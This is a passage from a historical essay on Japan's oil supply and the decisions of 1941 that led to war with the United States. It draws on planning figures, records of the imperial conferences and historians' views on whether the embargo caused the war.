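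Outsiders had no better information. Warshipsresearch's *Japanese naval oil storage on 27 June* (2024), a blog and not a strong source, describes a report by the American naval attaché in Tokyo just before the cutoff. The attaché put naval storage at 3.33 million tons or more. The estimates he gave for Japan's total stocks ranged from 6 million tons to almost 10.8 million. The low figure came from a Dutch source who admitted it might be too low, and the high one was a British estimate from December 1940 that the attaché thought more nearly correct. The Dutch source put annual use at around 5 million tons of crude and 0.94 million tons of gasoline. If we add these together, the stocks would last about a year by the low estimate and nearly two by the high one. Anyone in Washington who relied on this report would have had a range of about ten months for when Japan would run out.

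### Why a delay until March made the calculation fail

Suzuki told the Liaison Conference that if war began in early December, Japan would have to occupy the southern oil fields within four or five months. Even then, its supply would be dangerously low for a time. If war began in March 1942 instead, he said, demand would exceed supply by the middle of the second year of fighting, and Japan would be unable to continue.

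By the Board's figures, four more months without imports, at the peacetime rate, would use about 1.3 million kilolitres and leave about 7.1 million at the start of the war. The first year of fighting would then end with 1.2 million kilolitres in stock instead of 2.55 million. In the second year Japan would use 5 million and receive 2.6 million, so the stock would fall by 0.2 million a month and run out after six months. The delay would do so much damage because it would also postpone the capture of the southern wells, and Japan would have to rely on its stored oil for four extra months before any southern oil arrived.

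If there was a reserve of 1.5 million kilolitres, the conclusion is less certain. At the peacetime rate, Japan could have waited the four months, then used the reserve, and still had about 0.3 million kilolitres at the lowest point. But it was already using oil faster than that, and at 5.2 million kilolitres a year the wait would have used up slightly more than the reserve. So Suzuki's claim that Japan could not continue fighting was probably about right, though it depended on the forces using oil at almost a wartime rate while they waited.

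Donovan writes that Japan had to occupy the oil fields by March or run out of oil in about 18 months. In the monograph, March is instead when a delayed war would begin, and the 18 months would be counted from then. The monograph's version fits the arithmetic better, because even in a war begun in December, Japan did not need to hold the fields before April or May.

### Synthetic fuel

Suzuki rejected the idea that Japan could hold out by making more oil from coal, the obvious alternative to capturing oil fields or reaching an agreement with its suppliers. In October he said that the synthetic gasoline industry could not produce the various liquid fuels in any appreciable quantity. On 5 November he told an Imperial Conference that it was next to impossible to maintain the status quo by increasing synthetic production. Without such an increase, he expected that Japan could not resist its enemies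 after the following autumn.

Later production supports his judgment. The industry's peak output, in 1942, would have supplied the country at war for less than three weeks. Even if every plant in the Seven-Year Plan had worked and the industry had met its 1943 target, its output would have covered less than half of a year's wartime use. Japan also could not easily build more plants quickly. The Cabinet Planning Board had complained in July that the European war had cut off the German and Italian machinery Japan needed to produce strategic materials.

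The navy also believed that Germany made aviation fuel by liquefying coal directly, using the Bergius process. Miwa (2009), in *Japanese Navy and the Coal Direct Hydrogenation*, uses reports on German industry to argue that the Germans instead treated coal tar and pitch with hydrogen, then used further processes to raise the octane rating. He says the tar came from heating coal at low temperatures, a method the Japanese navy had rated poorly. If Miwa is right, Japan had put part of its effort into copying a success that Germany had not had. By the autumn of 1941, however, even choosing the right process would have come too late to replace imports in 1942.

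### The captured wells

New oil made up just over half of the total in the October calculation, 8.75 million of 17.15 million kilolitres. The planners could not know how badly the Dutch would damage the wells and refineries, or how quickly Japanese engineers could repair them. Suzuki had admitted in September that the plan depended on military success and might not go as expected.

The Board was too pessimistic on this point. Financial History (2020) reports that the wells and refineries were only partly destroyed. During the war, Allied experts estimated that Japan had obtained about 11 million barrels (1.75 million kilolitres) of crude from the Indies in 1942, twice the new oil that the Board had expected from all sources in the first year of war. They expected about 55 million barrels (8.7 million kilolitres) to be available in 1943, more than three times the Board's figure for the second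 year. That forecast was made from outside, so it may well be too high, but even half of it would have exceeded what Japan had planned for.

The gap may have been even larger. The monograph describes the new oil as production "in the event operations were carried out in the southern area". This could mean southern oil alone, or all of Japan's new oil, including synthetic fuel and oil from its own wells. Those home sources produced perhaps 0.6 million kilolitres a year at their peak. If the Board included them, it expected only about 0.2 million kilolitres from the southern area in the first year, and Japan obtained several times that amount there.

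Japan also had to ship the oil thousands of kilometres home, where most of the demand was. Financial History puts shipments to Japan at about 1.75 million barrels in August 1943. At that rate, a year's shipments would be 21 million barrels, or 3.3 million kilolitres. That was more than the 2.6 million kilolitres in the Board's plan for the second year, but too little for the third, when the plan required 5.3 million kilolitres, or about 2.8 million barrels a month. It was also far less than the Allied experts thought the Indies could produce, though the forces in the south used some of the oil that was not shipped. One month may be unrepresentative, but the figure suggests that shipping had become a tighter limit than production.

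### The ships

As early as July, the Board called sea transport a bottleneck and warned that Japan would lose ships faster than it could build them unless it immediately gained control of the sea and the air bases in the southern area. By the autumn, it projected that this would happen even if the campaign went well. Suzuki expected Japan to lose between 0.8 and 1 million gross tons of shipping a year and to build about 0.6 million.

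A loss of 0.2 to 0.4 million tons a year would total 0.6 to 1.2 million tons over three years. Suzuki had said Japan needed at least 3 million gross tons of shipping outside military use to keep up its supplies of materials. If it had started with exactly that amount, these losses would have removed a fifth to two-fifths of it. The Board believed it could make up the losses by requisitioning more ships, but requisitioning takes ships from other users without adding to the total. These figures also covered merchant ships in general, and ordinary freighters could not easily replace lost oil tankers.

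The manuscript that Suzuki read to the Imperial Conference of 5 November contained the same figures but still concluded that Japan could maintain enough transport. No one present pointed out the contradiction. The historian Atsushi Moriyama told The Japan Times that Suzuki had apparently adopted a navy simulation in which losses fell as the war went on. The simulation used shipping losses from the First World War and left out damage from enemy aircraft.

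Losses in fact rose, mainly because of the American submarine campaign. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy* notes that by the end of the second year Japan was losing more ships than it built. General Sato Kenryo, a wartime head of the army's military affairs, wrote in his 1976 memoir that Japan's ability to continue the war had depended on how much shipping it lost. He called the mistaken estimate the biggest cause of Japan's defeat. He may have overstated this, since he was an army man and the navy had supplied the numbers, but the oil figures support his view that ships were important.

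The navy also began to worry about its fuel use much earlier than the plan implied. According to Financial History, the battles of the Coral Sea and Midway in mid-1942 consumed so much fuel that naval officers felt unable to make full use of their battleships in later campaigns. By June 1944 the fleet had to choose its position for ease of refuelling rather than for tactical reasons. The Board's warning that aviation fuel would run short in the second or third year of war proved broadly right, as the shortage reduced naval pilots' flying time. By April 1945 Japan had almost no merchant fleet left to bring oil from the south.

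## How Tokyo weighed yielding, waiting and attacking

Japan's leaders knew they might lose some trade by occupying southern Indochina, but they had no plan for losing nearly all of it. According to *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, the government and the high command seem to have put the chance of a complete economic break at fifty-fifty or less. The army and navy began to plan in earnest for a war against the United States, Britain and the Netherlands together only after the asset freeze.

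Japan now had three broad choices. It could yield to the American terms, which meant above all withdrawing from China, and get its oil back. It could wait, living on its stocks and whatever fuel it could make from coal. Or it could attack and take the oil of the southern area.

Tokyo tried diplomacy first. On 5 August it sent Nomura, its ambassador in Washington, a proposal limited to Indochina. Japan would advance no further and would leave Indochina once the war in China was over. In return, the United States would restore normal trade, help Japan buy materials from the Dutch East Indies and withdraw its recent reinforcements from the southwest Pacific. Konoye, the prime minister, then offered to meet Roosevelt in person. Washington turned down the proposal and would not agree to a meeting until the two governments had settled the main issues. On 3 September it asked Japan to accept four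 principles beforehand: respect for every nation's territory and sovereignty, non-interference in other countries' affairs, equal opportunity for trade, and no change to the status quo in the Pacific. Japan could hardly accept the first principle while keeping its army in China.

### Four plans for taking the oil

Meanwhile the army and navy staffs planned how to seize the southern area before Japan's stocks ran low. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy* describes four sequences of attack that they had compared by mid-August.

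| Order of attack | Who favoured it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch East Indies first, then Malaya and the Philippines | Neither service | Strong British and American bases would lie behind the advance |
| Philippines, Borneo, Java, Sumatra, then Malaya | Navy | Sumatra and Malaya might be too well defended by the time Japanese forces arrived |
| Malaya, Sumatra, Borneo, Java, then the Philippines | Army | The Americans could strengthen the Philippines and cut the supply line |
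| Philippines and Malaya together, then south along both routes | Both, as a compromise | War with the United States from the first day |

The army's plan to attack the Philippines last offered the best chance of keeping the United States out of the war for a while, as Germany claimed it would. The planners gave it up because they expected the islands to become impregnable in the meantime.

In October the leaders asked more directly whether Japan could fight only the Dutch, or only the Dutch and the British. *Conclusions Reached After Study*, a record of the answers, treats this as impossible for political and military reasons. The planners had no doubt that the three Western governments had an understanding to stand together. They thought the United States wanted the region's rubber and tin, would see a threat to the Philippines, and would lose its influence over China if it stayed out.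 They also thought the American public would sooner fight for the Pacific than for Europe. Militarily, an advance on the Indies would leave Japan's flank open to attack from Singapore, Hong Kong and the Philippines. If Japan started with the Dutch alone, it would also lose the advantage of striking the stronger powers first.

Jeffrey Record, writing on HistoryNet in 2012, asks whether this was a mistake. The Philippines had few of the resources Japan wanted, and many members of Congress were isolationists who might have refused to declare war over British or Dutch colonies. Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins later recalled that the President had worried Japan would avoid attacking Americans. Record also quotes a judgment in the US Army's official history that the United States might have stayed out of the war if Japan had bypassed the Philippines and Hawaii.

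The planners reasonably feared an attack on their flank, since the Americans could have built up forces in the Philippines and then chosen when to strike. But they treated an eventual war with the United States as certain when it was only likely. They had themselves concluded that the United States might not enter the war immediately and might try to delay. They gave up that possible delay because they thought Japan would be weaker by the time war came.

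### The conference of 6 September

A Liaison Conference agreed on a new policy on 3 September, and an Imperial Conference ratified it three days later. Japan would complete its preparations for war while using every diplomatic means to get its demands met. If there was little prospect of diplomatic success by early October, it would resolve to fight. The postwar studies say preparations were also to be finished by early October, but JACAR's *The 6th Imperial Conference* gives late October. The later date is more likely, because at the end of September the service chiefs were still aiming to be ready by early November.

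The conference also fixed Japan's minimum demands. The United States and Britain were to restore trade, supply the goods Japan urgently needed and stop strengthening their forces in the Far East. They were also to stop aiding Chiang Kai-shek's Chinese government at Chungking and close the Burma road, its supply route. In return, Japan would not use Indochina as a base for attacking any neighbour except China, would leave Indochina after a just peace, and would respect the neutrality of the Philippines. *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War* holds that the government still expected more from diplomacy than from war. If so, it expected a great deal, because these terms required the Americans to abandon China as well as sell oil.

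Admiral Nagano, chief of the Naval General Staff, made the military case in *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano*. He told the conference that Japan's supplies of oil and other war materials were shrinking daily, while the Western powers were rapidly strengthening their defences in the Far East. He said that by the second half of 1942, Japan would find it difficult to oppose the United States.

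Nagano thought Japan had a good chance of beating the Anglo-American fleet if it came out early to fight within reach of Japan's land-based aircraft, but he did not promise victory in the war. Winning that battle would not end the war, because the enemy could fall back on its greater industry and resources. Japan could not subdue the enemy by invasion or break its "will to fight". Japan least wanted a long war, and the best it could do was to seize strategic points and raw materials quickly and hold them. After that, the result would depend mostly on Japan's total strength and on events elsewhere in the world. Nagano argued that Japan should decide soon because its chances would only get worse, but he also urged the conference to avoid any war that could be avoided.

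### The demand for a decision by 15 October

On 24 September Nagano and Sugiyama, the army chief of staff, asked the government to choose between diplomacy and war by 15 October. They wanted to finish most of the southern campaign by mid-March, in case the Soviet Union attacked in the north, so they had to begin it by mid-November. They argued that every day's delay helped the enemy. The army had begun moving troops to south China and Formosa (Taiwan) on 23 September.

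*Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy* treats this demand as the turning point. Its Japanese compilers argue that military plans had served diplomacy until then, and that afterwards diplomacy had to fit the military timetable. That is probably right about the effect, but Konoye and his ministers had already accepted the principle of a deadline on 6 September, so the service chiefs did not impose it. According to the historian Eri Hotta, speaking in Carnegie Council's *Japan 1941* (2013), Konoye had let the military prepare for war while he tried to arrange a meeting with Roosevelt, which he expected to make the preparations unnecessary.

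The American reply of 2 October largely ended that hope. Washington said it would be dangerous for the leaders to meet without prior agreement, and insisted on its four principles. Britain's ambassador in Tokyo, Craigie, told London on 5 October that the Americans were playing for time and that it would be foolish to waste the opportunity. A month earlier, Nomura had warned his government that Washington could achieve the aims of a war with Japan without bloodshed, just by keeping up the economic pressure.

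### The ministers' meeting of 12 October

Konoye called four ministers to his house outside Tokyo on 12 October: Tojo Hideki of the army, Oikawa of the navy, Toyoda of the foreign ministry and Suzuki of the Planning Board. The surviving accounts differ in emphasis, but in all of them the main dispute was over whether Japan should withdraw its troops from China.

Tojo later said in *War Minister Togo's Testimony* (the title misprints his name) that Konoye and Toyoda had proposed accepting the American demand for a complete withdrawal, then negotiating separately with China about keeping some troops there. No one in the cabinet came closer to yielding than this, though the proposal was partly a way to avoid withdrawing fully.

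Tojo rejected the proposal, saying it would not satisfy the Americans because they wanted an immediate and unconditional withdrawal. He argued that giving in would throw away four years of sacrifice and make the Chinese despise Japan. He expected new wars with China and trouble in Manchuria and Korea to follow. He also pointed out that Japan and the United States still disagreed about trade and Japan's pact with Germany, so even a concession on troops might not bring back the oil.

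Oikawa left the choice to Konoye, although the navy he represented would do most of the fighting against the United States. He asked only that the government keep to whichever course it chose, and not try diplomacy for two or three months and then ask the navy to fight. According to JACAR's account of the meeting, which draws on army records, Konoye called Oikawa's reticence a complete avoidance of responsibility.

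Konoye said he had great confidence in diplomacy and could not take responsibility for a war, according to minutes taken by his chief cabinet secretary. When Tojo reminded him that he had agreed to the policy of 6 September, Konoye answered that it applied only when diplomacy had become utterly hopeless. Toyoda, the foreign minister, would not say he was confident that diplomacy would succeed.

The five ministers finally approved a statement that made little sense. They would keep negotiating and stop their military preparations, but would accept only an agreement that left the stationing of troops in China unchanged and protected everything Japan had gained there. These terms ruled out the concession that Konoye and Toyoda thought might work.

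Two days later Tojo proposed that the whole cabinet resign. He argued that nobody could yet tell whether the talks would succeed and that the navy had not made clear whether it would fight. He said ministers who could not carry out the policy of 6 September should therefore make way for a government that could reconsider it. The cabinet resigned on 16 October, and the Emperor asked Tojo to form the next one. Through his adviser Kido, the Emperor also told Tojo to review the situation without being bound by the September decision. Hotta thinks Tojo took this instruction seriously and at first tried to avert war.

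### Why December and not March

The new cabinet and the service chiefs discussed eleven groups of questions from 23 to 30 October, including the war in Europe, shipping, finance, German help and American demands. The question with the greatest practical effect was what would happen if Japan put off war until about March 1942.

The review's diplomatic answer actually favoured March. The planners expected the German war to weaken the Soviet Union's forces in the Far East further over the winter and to tie down British forces elsewhere. The military answer was that a delay would put Japan at a great disadvantage and make offensive operations "absolutely impossible". The planners gave figures for the forces Japan would have to defeat:

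- Air strength in the Philippines, Malaya and the Dutch East Indies had grown by a little over 10 per cent in two months.
- Five more air bases in the Philippines and six in Malaya would be ready early in the new year.
- The armies in the Philippines and Malaya were receiving about 4,000 more men a month between them.

At those rates, a delay of four months would have added about 16,000 soldiers and increased air strength by a little over a fifth. That would have made the campaign harder, but not necessarily impossible. The planners' conclusion depended less on the growth they had measured than on their expectation that the rates would rise sharply if relations worsened, and their fear that by spring Japan might have to fight the Soviet Union at the same time.

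Japan had a naval advantage in the Pacific that it expected to lose. Nagano told the Imperial Conference of 5 November that the ratio of Japanese to American naval strength was 7.5 to 10. But 40 per cent of the American navy was in the Atlantic, so the ratio in the Pacific was 7.5 to 6. The high command expected American naval strength to grow greatly in the second half of 1942, and the Americans could also move ships from the Atlantic to the Pacific.

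Japan therefore faced two deadlines. Its stored oil had to last until the captured wells could replace it, and its forces had to capture those wells before the defenders became too strong. If American forces had not been growing, Japan could have negotiated until its stocks approached the minimum it needed for a campaign. It would have had less reason to fight at all if its oil had not been running down. As it was, each month of waiting left Japan with less fuel and stronger opponents. The planners concluded that a war should begin in early December at the latest.

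### The choice of 1 and 2 November

A Liaison Conference then compared three plans: keep negotiating and be patient even if the talks failed, go to war at once, or negotiate while preparing for war and fight if the talks failed. *Testimony by War Minister Tojo before the International Military Tribunal* gives the fullest account of the arguments, but Tojo was on trial and had good reason to make the debate sound careful and reluctant. He mostly does not say who made which argument.

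None of the plans involved accepting the American terms. Those who wanted to wait and those who wanted to fight both started from the position that Japan could not accept the terms of 2 October as they stood. The questions set for the October review included how far Japan could soften its demands, and how its position in China would change if it accepted the American terms completely. *Conclusions Reached After Study* answers neither question. It says only that Japan had no hope of getting its minimum demands met quickly. The leaders had calculated how much oil Japan would lose by waiting, but they do not seem to have examined the consequences of yielding nearly as carefully.

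Those who favoured waiting said it would be foolhardy to fight the United States and Britain while Japan was still fighting in China. They thought Japan could get by if it solved its liquid fuel problem, so they wanted it to make synthetic oil. Their opponents replied that without imports the navy and the air forces would have to stop operating within two years. Even if Japan suspended much of its munitions production, it would need four to seven years to reach the minimum synthetic output of four million tons a year. On these figures Japan would be short of fuel for at least two years, so waiting could work only if the United States relented in the meantime.

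The high command wanted war at once, arguing that further talks would only help the Americans to delay. Its members said that November had the best weather for the landings, that December would be difficult but possible, and that after that Japan would have no opportunity for a year. They may have exaggerated the problem of the weather, since the October review had considered starting the war in March and rejected it mainly because the enemy was growing stronger.

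Others answered that Japan could keep talking for as long as the military timetable allowed. They thought preparations for war might even make the Americans more careful, and Japan would lose nothing by them if it then had to fight. The conference adopted this plan of negotiating while preparing for war at two in the morning on 2 November. Togo Shigenori, the foreign minister, and Kaya, the finance minister, withheld their votes until later that morning. Tojo says the main contest had been between this plan and waiting, so the two ministers had probably preferred to wait.

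The Imperial Conference of 5 November confirmed that Japan would take up arms at the beginning of December unless the negotiations succeeded by midnight on 30 November. Sugiyama estimated that conquering the Philippines would take 53 days, Malaya 100 and the Dutch East Indies 150. The last figure, about five months, matched the limit Suzuki had set for capturing the oil fields. Sugiyama added that the campaign would take longer if the United States sent its fleet or the Soviet Union entered the war.

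### The raid on Pearl Harbor

Japan meant the raid to keep the American fleet away during those months. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who commanded Japan's Combined Fleet, thought it too dangerous to leave the American fleet intact on the flank of forces advancing south, according to Record's HistoryNet article. Pearl Harbor mattered because ships based there could interrupt the southern campaign; it had no oil fields for Japan to capture.

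This was a change from the navy's usual plan. Its plan for 1940 was to destroy American forces in the Far East, then wait to intercept the main fleet as it crossed the Pacific. Nagano was still describing such a battle on 6 September 1941. But this plan let the Americans choose the timing, and their fleet might have arrived while Japanese troops were still at sea or fighting for the oil fields.

The navy tested its plans in war games at the Naval Staff College in Tokyo from 10 to 13 September. Most of the officers worked on the southern campaign, while a small group secretly studied the raid on Hawaii. Yamamoto, the raid's main advocate, was also the chief referee. Hotta told the Carnegie Council that Nagano at first rejected the raid as too risky, because Japan might lose its ships in a war he did not expect it to win. She places this in late October, but the navy had informally adopted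 an operations plan that included the raid by 20 October, so probably he either refused earlier than she says or had already lost the argument.

Japan's leaders also hoped for a political effect. Hotta says they thought the United States might propose a settlement after heavy losses to its fleet, though Japan had no plan of its own for ending the war. Rear Admiral Nakazawa, quoted by Record, believed that Americans lacked unity and would lose the will to fight after a severe first blow. This contradicted what Nagano had told the Emperor's conference two months earlier, that Japan could not break that will. The raid instead united Americans and made a compromise peace far less likely.

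Few of the people who approved the war could weigh this risk. The two chiefs of staff, the war minister and the navy minister knew about the raid, but the high command did not officially tell the rest of the cabinet. A foreign minister who knew the target might have warned that an attack on American territory would make later negotiations much harder.

### Plans A and B

On 5 November the Imperial Conference also approved two offers to the United States. The first, Plan A, proposed a general settlement. After making peace with China, Japan would withdraw most of its troops from there within two years and all of its troops from Indochina. It would accept equal trading rights in China if the same rule applied throughout the world, and it would decide for itself what its pact with Germany required. But Japanese troops would stay in parts of north China and Mongolia and on the island of Hainan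 for a "necessary period", which JACAR's *The 7th Imperial Conference* gives as about 25 years. Tokyo considered these terms a large concession, though they would have looked to Washington like a long occupation.

Plan B was a smaller bargain in case Plan A failed. Neither country would make an armed advance in southeast Asia or the South Pacific, except in Indochina, where Japan already had troops. The United States would supply oil, restore trade to what it had been before the July freeze and help Japan get materials from the Dutch East Indies. Japan could offer to move its troops at once to northern Indochina from the south, which they had entered in July.

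Plan B also required the United States not to hinder peace between Japan and China. Togo explained on 24 November that this meant ending American aid to Chiang, and that Japan could not drop the condition. Roosevelt would therefore have had to supply oil to Japan while ending aid to China, which went beyond restoring the position before the freeze.

Nomura presented Plan A to Hull on 7 November and to Roosevelt on the 10th. By then he had heard that the two men had a confirmed report of Japan's intention to act and regarded the interview as a formality. On 13 November he advised Tokyo to be patient for another month or two, until the course of the world war became clearer. He expected a long war that the side able to hold out longer would win, whatever happened in the first battles. His advice did not fit Tokyo's timetable, and the government told him to present Plan B, which he did on 20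 November.

Hull objected to the demand concerning Chiang. He also said that moving the troops to northern Indochina would do little good, because they would still tie down other countries' forces. Nomura thought this remark showed that Hull did not understand military matters. Hull saw no reason why Tokyo could not wait a few more days for an answer. Tokyo extended its deadline for an agreement from 25 to 29 November.

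### The Hull note

Hull replied on 26 November. The Americans had drafted a temporary truce but dropped it, and Hull instead gave Nomura a proposal for a general settlement, now known as the Hull note. Japan was to withdraw all its forces from China and Indochina and support no Chinese government except Chiang's. The United States would then release Japanese funds and negotiate a trade agreement. The note was marked tentative and set no deadline. By Nomura's account, Hull said that it was only a proposal and that he was not insisting on an immediate withdrawal.

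Tokyo did not treat the American note as a basis for bargaining. In *Testimony by Prime Minister Tojo before the International Military Tribunal*, Tojo said that everyone at the Liaison Conference of 27 November was dumbfounded by its severity and concluded that it was an ultimatum, which the Americans had written knowing that Japan would refuse. Tojo's defence depended partly on this interpretation, but Privy Council President Hara, who usually asked the questions at Imperial Conferences, also saw nothing new in the American attitude and no room for further concessions.

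The leaders were not sure what the note demanded. On 1 December Hara asked whether "China" included Manchuria, which Japan had controlled since the early 1930s. Togo said he was not certain but believed it did, although the Americans had seemed to accept Manchuria's separate status in April. Nobody proposed asking Washington. If the Americans had meant to exclude Manchuria, Japan would have had much less to lose by accepting.

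The carriers had left their anchorage in the Kurile Islands for Hawaii on 26 November, Japanese time, before the note reached Tokyo. Their orders still left Japan able to avoid war, and Tojo told Hara that Japan would halt its forces if the United States gave way before the fighting began. But the rule adopted on 5 November already called for war if the talks failed, and the note made it much harder to argue for another extension.

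### The last objections

On 29 November the Emperor heard the opinions of eight former prime ministers. Two of them, the retired admirals Yonai and Okada, said that Japan should stay out of war even if the negotiations failed. They feared that its supplies would fall so quickly in wartime that the navy could no longer fight. According to Tojo, in *Testimony by Prime Minister Tojo before the International Military Tribunal*, none of the others supported them. Tojo raised the question of how the war would end. He said that the leaders had considered asking the Soviet Union or the Vatican to mediate but had not found a plan they were confident in, and he invited suggestions.

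The next day the Emperor told Tojo that his brother, Prince Takamatsu, had said the navy wanted to avoid war. Tojo answered that everyone did, but Japan had no alternative. He advised the Emperor to question Nagano and the new navy minister, Shimada. By seven that evening the Emperor had allowed the final conference to go ahead, so presumably the two men had not confirmed the prince's report.

The Imperial Conference of 1 December approved war against the United States, Britain and the Netherlands, and the Emperor did not speak. Hara was sure that Japan would win the opening battles but thought a long war would be extremely difficult. He consented because he saw no alternative, believing that further concessions would cancel even the gains of the 1894–95 war against China.

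### Was the decision rational?

Many later writers have struggled to explain why Japan started a war that its own leaders doubted it could win. Record quotes the French political theorist Raymond Aron, who called the decision senseless, and Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the intelligence failure at Pearl Harbor, who thought it unrealistic to suppose that the United States would accept its losses after a short struggle.

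The political scientist Scott Sagan disagrees. In passages quoted by HistoryNet, he argues that Japan's decision to go to war was rational, meaning that its leaders consciously tried to get the best result as judged by a consistent set of values. He describes "a prolonged, agonizing debate between two repugnant alternatives." On this view, a small chance of keeping the empire by war could look better than surrendering it or slowly running out of oil.

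The records support Sagan on several points. The leaders compared starting dates, estimated their supplies and seriously debated whether to wait. Nagano did not hide that Japan's position was weak. Record largely accepts Sagan's view but gives more weight to national pride and to racial beliefs about American softness. Without those beliefs, the leaders had little reason to expect the United States to stop fighting before it had won.

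Hotta puts more emphasis on what the leaders failed to say. Civilian and military leaders met over 70 times in the year before the war, so in her view the civilians cannot claim that the military simply took over. But these meetings did not bring out the strongest objections. The service chiefs took bolder positions than they privately believed in, partly to satisfy aggressive younger officers. The army could not openly offer to leave China and relied on Konoye to find a diplomatic way out. The Emperor later said he had feared that opposing the war would provoke a coup like the one attempted in 1936.

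The two explanations are compatible, because people can reason carefully from claims that some of them privately doubt. By Sagan's definition, the choice may have been rational for each leader given what he had heard, but what he heard depended on whether his colleagues were candid. Oikawa's silence on 12 October is probably the clearest example. If he had said plainly that the navy could not win, the army would have struggled to insist on a war it could not fight alone. Tojo himself cited the navy's uncertainty as a reason for the cabinet to resign.

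Even if the navy had been franker, the army would have refused to leave China. Frankness would more likely have strengthened the case for waiting than the case for accepting American terms, and Japan would have kept using up its oil.

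## Whether the embargo caused the war

People who say the oil cutoff caused the Pacific war may mean that it led Japan to attack in December 1941 rather than a year or two later, that it turned a possible war into a nearly certain one, or that there would have been no war without it. The evidence best supports the claim that the cutoff made war nearly certain. It clearly affected the date as well, though other pressures did too. Nobody can show that peace would have lasted if the oil had kept flowing.

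### The date

Oil explains much of the timing. By Suzuki's October figures, Japan could sustain a war that began in December but not one that began in March. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy* adds that the cutoff sped up the navy's preparations. The navy's mobilisation plans had assumed a war with one country at a time. It now had to prepare to fight three while it still had enough fuel to carry out its plans, and the high command asked for a deadline to speed up the work.

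The Japanese high command also expected American naval strength to grow greatly in the second half of 1942. If Japan's leaders meant to fight the United States at all, they would have wanted to start before then even with plenty of oil. On that reasoning, the cutoff brought the war forward by perhaps six months. It had a larger effect only if Japan would otherwise have chosen not to fight.

### What Japan had decided before the freeze

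When Japanese troops entered southern Indochina, Japan had no plan for a total war, which would mobilise the whole country as well as its armed forces. In September 1940 the Privy Council had asked the army and navy ministers how Japan would fight the United States if its new pact with Germany led to war. They answered evasively, giving broad policy but no specific strategy. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy* concludes that the American, British and Dutch measures "virtually forced" Japan to study a war against all three. Its Japanese compilers had reason to blame outside pressure, but the planning dates they give support this conclusion.

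Hosoya (1968) argues in *Miscalculations in Deterrent Policy* that American sanctions failed to restrain Japan and instead stimulated its expansion southward and even its determination to fight. He blames hard-liners in Washington who did not understand the structure of Japan's foreign policy. Hard-liners in Tokyo reacted much as his argument would suggest. They preferred war to the shame of withdrawing from China and Indochina, according to *A High-Stakes Gamble*, Kingston's review of Eri Hotta's book on the decision for war.

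But Japan was planning to move south well before the freeze. In the spring of 1941 Hitler and his foreign minister, Ribbentrop, urged Matsuoka to take Singapore, and the Japanese army in particular began to favour an invasion of Malaya. Planners thought a landing there would be impossible without bases in Thailand or southern Indochina, and the navy began to study operations against the British from either. Russett (1972) writes in *No Clear and Present Danger* that the army and navy staffs had by then agreed that military action in the southwest Pacific would mean war with the United States.

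Japan's decision of 2 July shows the same willingness to take risks. *Review of the diplomatic conversations between the United States and Japan*, an appendix to the Congressional report on Pearl Harbor, quotes the decision's terms from Konoye's memoirs. They required that even a Japanese attack on the Soviet Union not seriously obstruct preparations for war with Britain and the United States.

This evidence shows that Japan was willing to risk war, but not that it had decided to start one. The Malaya plan dealt with Britain alone, and the policy of 2 July still relied on diplomacy to keep the Americans out. Japan's leaders set deadlines for war only after the oil cutoff.

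Japan went into southern Indochina in July mainly to frighten the Dutch into an oil agreement, after Washington had spent a year putting one material after another under export licence. If Hosoya is right that sanctions encouraged the move south, these earlier controls may have helped cause the occupation that led to the freeze.

### Aggression, sanctions and raw materials

Record (2009), in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, calls Japanese aggression in East Asia the root cause of the war, but also argues that the American measures left Tokyo with few choices. By his figures, the freeze and the matching British and Dutch actions destroyed between half and three-quarters of Japan's foreign trade, and Japan could regain it only by abandoning its empire. He thinks any great power would have found that unacceptable.

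These two judgments are compatible. Japan's conquests explain why it was in conflict with the United States, and the sanctions help explain why the conflict became a war that winter. But Record also thinks war was "probably inevitable" by the end of 1941, given Japan's ambitions and its alliance with Germany. If he is right, the cutoff made less difference than his account of Tokyo's choices suggests.

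Russett puts more of the blame on Washington. He argues that Japan would not have attacked without the cutoff, and that sanctions made inevitable "an otherwise avoidable war" over interests that were not vital to the United States. In his account, Japan mainly wanted to keep its position in China and turned south because it lacked the materials to go on fighting there. He says that early in 1941 Washington would apparently have settled for a halt in China, but that it demanded a full withdrawal once it saw the sanctions were hurting. He also thinks Japan's pact with Germany had become fragile, so there was little danger of the two acting together.

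Russett's best evidence is the navy's position. He writes that the navy might have been willing to give up the China campaign but would not accept an indefinite stalemate in which it ran out of fuel. If oil had still been arriving, the navy would have had much less reason to demand a decision that autumn. Japan might still have gone to war in 1942, because the navy would have kept losing its advantage over the Americans and the policy of 2 July left Japan free to expand further if Germany did well.

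Historians also disagree about what the two countries were fighting over. Marshall (1995), in *To Have and Have Not*, argues that it was the raw materials of Southeast Asia. In 1940 the United States consumed 60 per cent of the world's rubber and 40 per cent of its tin, and Hornbeck wrote that year that the country would have to fight any power that threatened to cut its trade with the region. Paul Schroeder and others had argued earlier that the war came about over China. If they are right, Washington could probably have avoided war by postponing its demands about China, whereas Marshall's argument implies that peace also required Japan to leave Malaya and the Indies alone, whatever the two governments agreed about oil.

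### An earlier and firmer embargo

Some American officials wanted to cut off the oil in 1940, when Japan was less ready to fight. It had no bases in southern Indochina and no neutrality pact with the Soviet Union. An embargo then would also have left Japan with less oil in store, since the United States shipped it 11.5 million barrels of crude and fuel oil that year, equal to roughly a quarter of the reserve Japan held in the summer of 1941.

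Peace would have held only if Tokyo had given up its war in China before this smaller reserve ran out. The army's conduct in 1941 suggests it would have refused. Roosevelt did not expect Japan to yield either. According to Record, he told Hull and Welles in October 1940 that cutting off oil would force Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies. With less oil in reserve, Japan would have had to attack sooner.

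China had the most to gain from an embargo in 1940, because Japanese forces there would have run short of fuel a year earlier. Britain would have taken the greatest risk, because it was fighting Germany without a major ally and could have spared very little for Malaya. Japan would have faced stronger colonial powers if the embargo had come before the fall of France, but the 1911 commercial treaty ruled out an embargo until January 1940.

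### No response to southern Indochina

If Roosevelt had merely protested in July 1941, Japan could have kept importing the millions of barrels of oil it already had licences for. Peace would then have depended on Japan stopping at Indochina, which was possible because Tokyo still hoped to get its oil by threats and diplomacy. But for peace to last, either the Dutch would have had to give in, or Japan would have had to accept another refusal while its forces were within reach of the Dutch wells.

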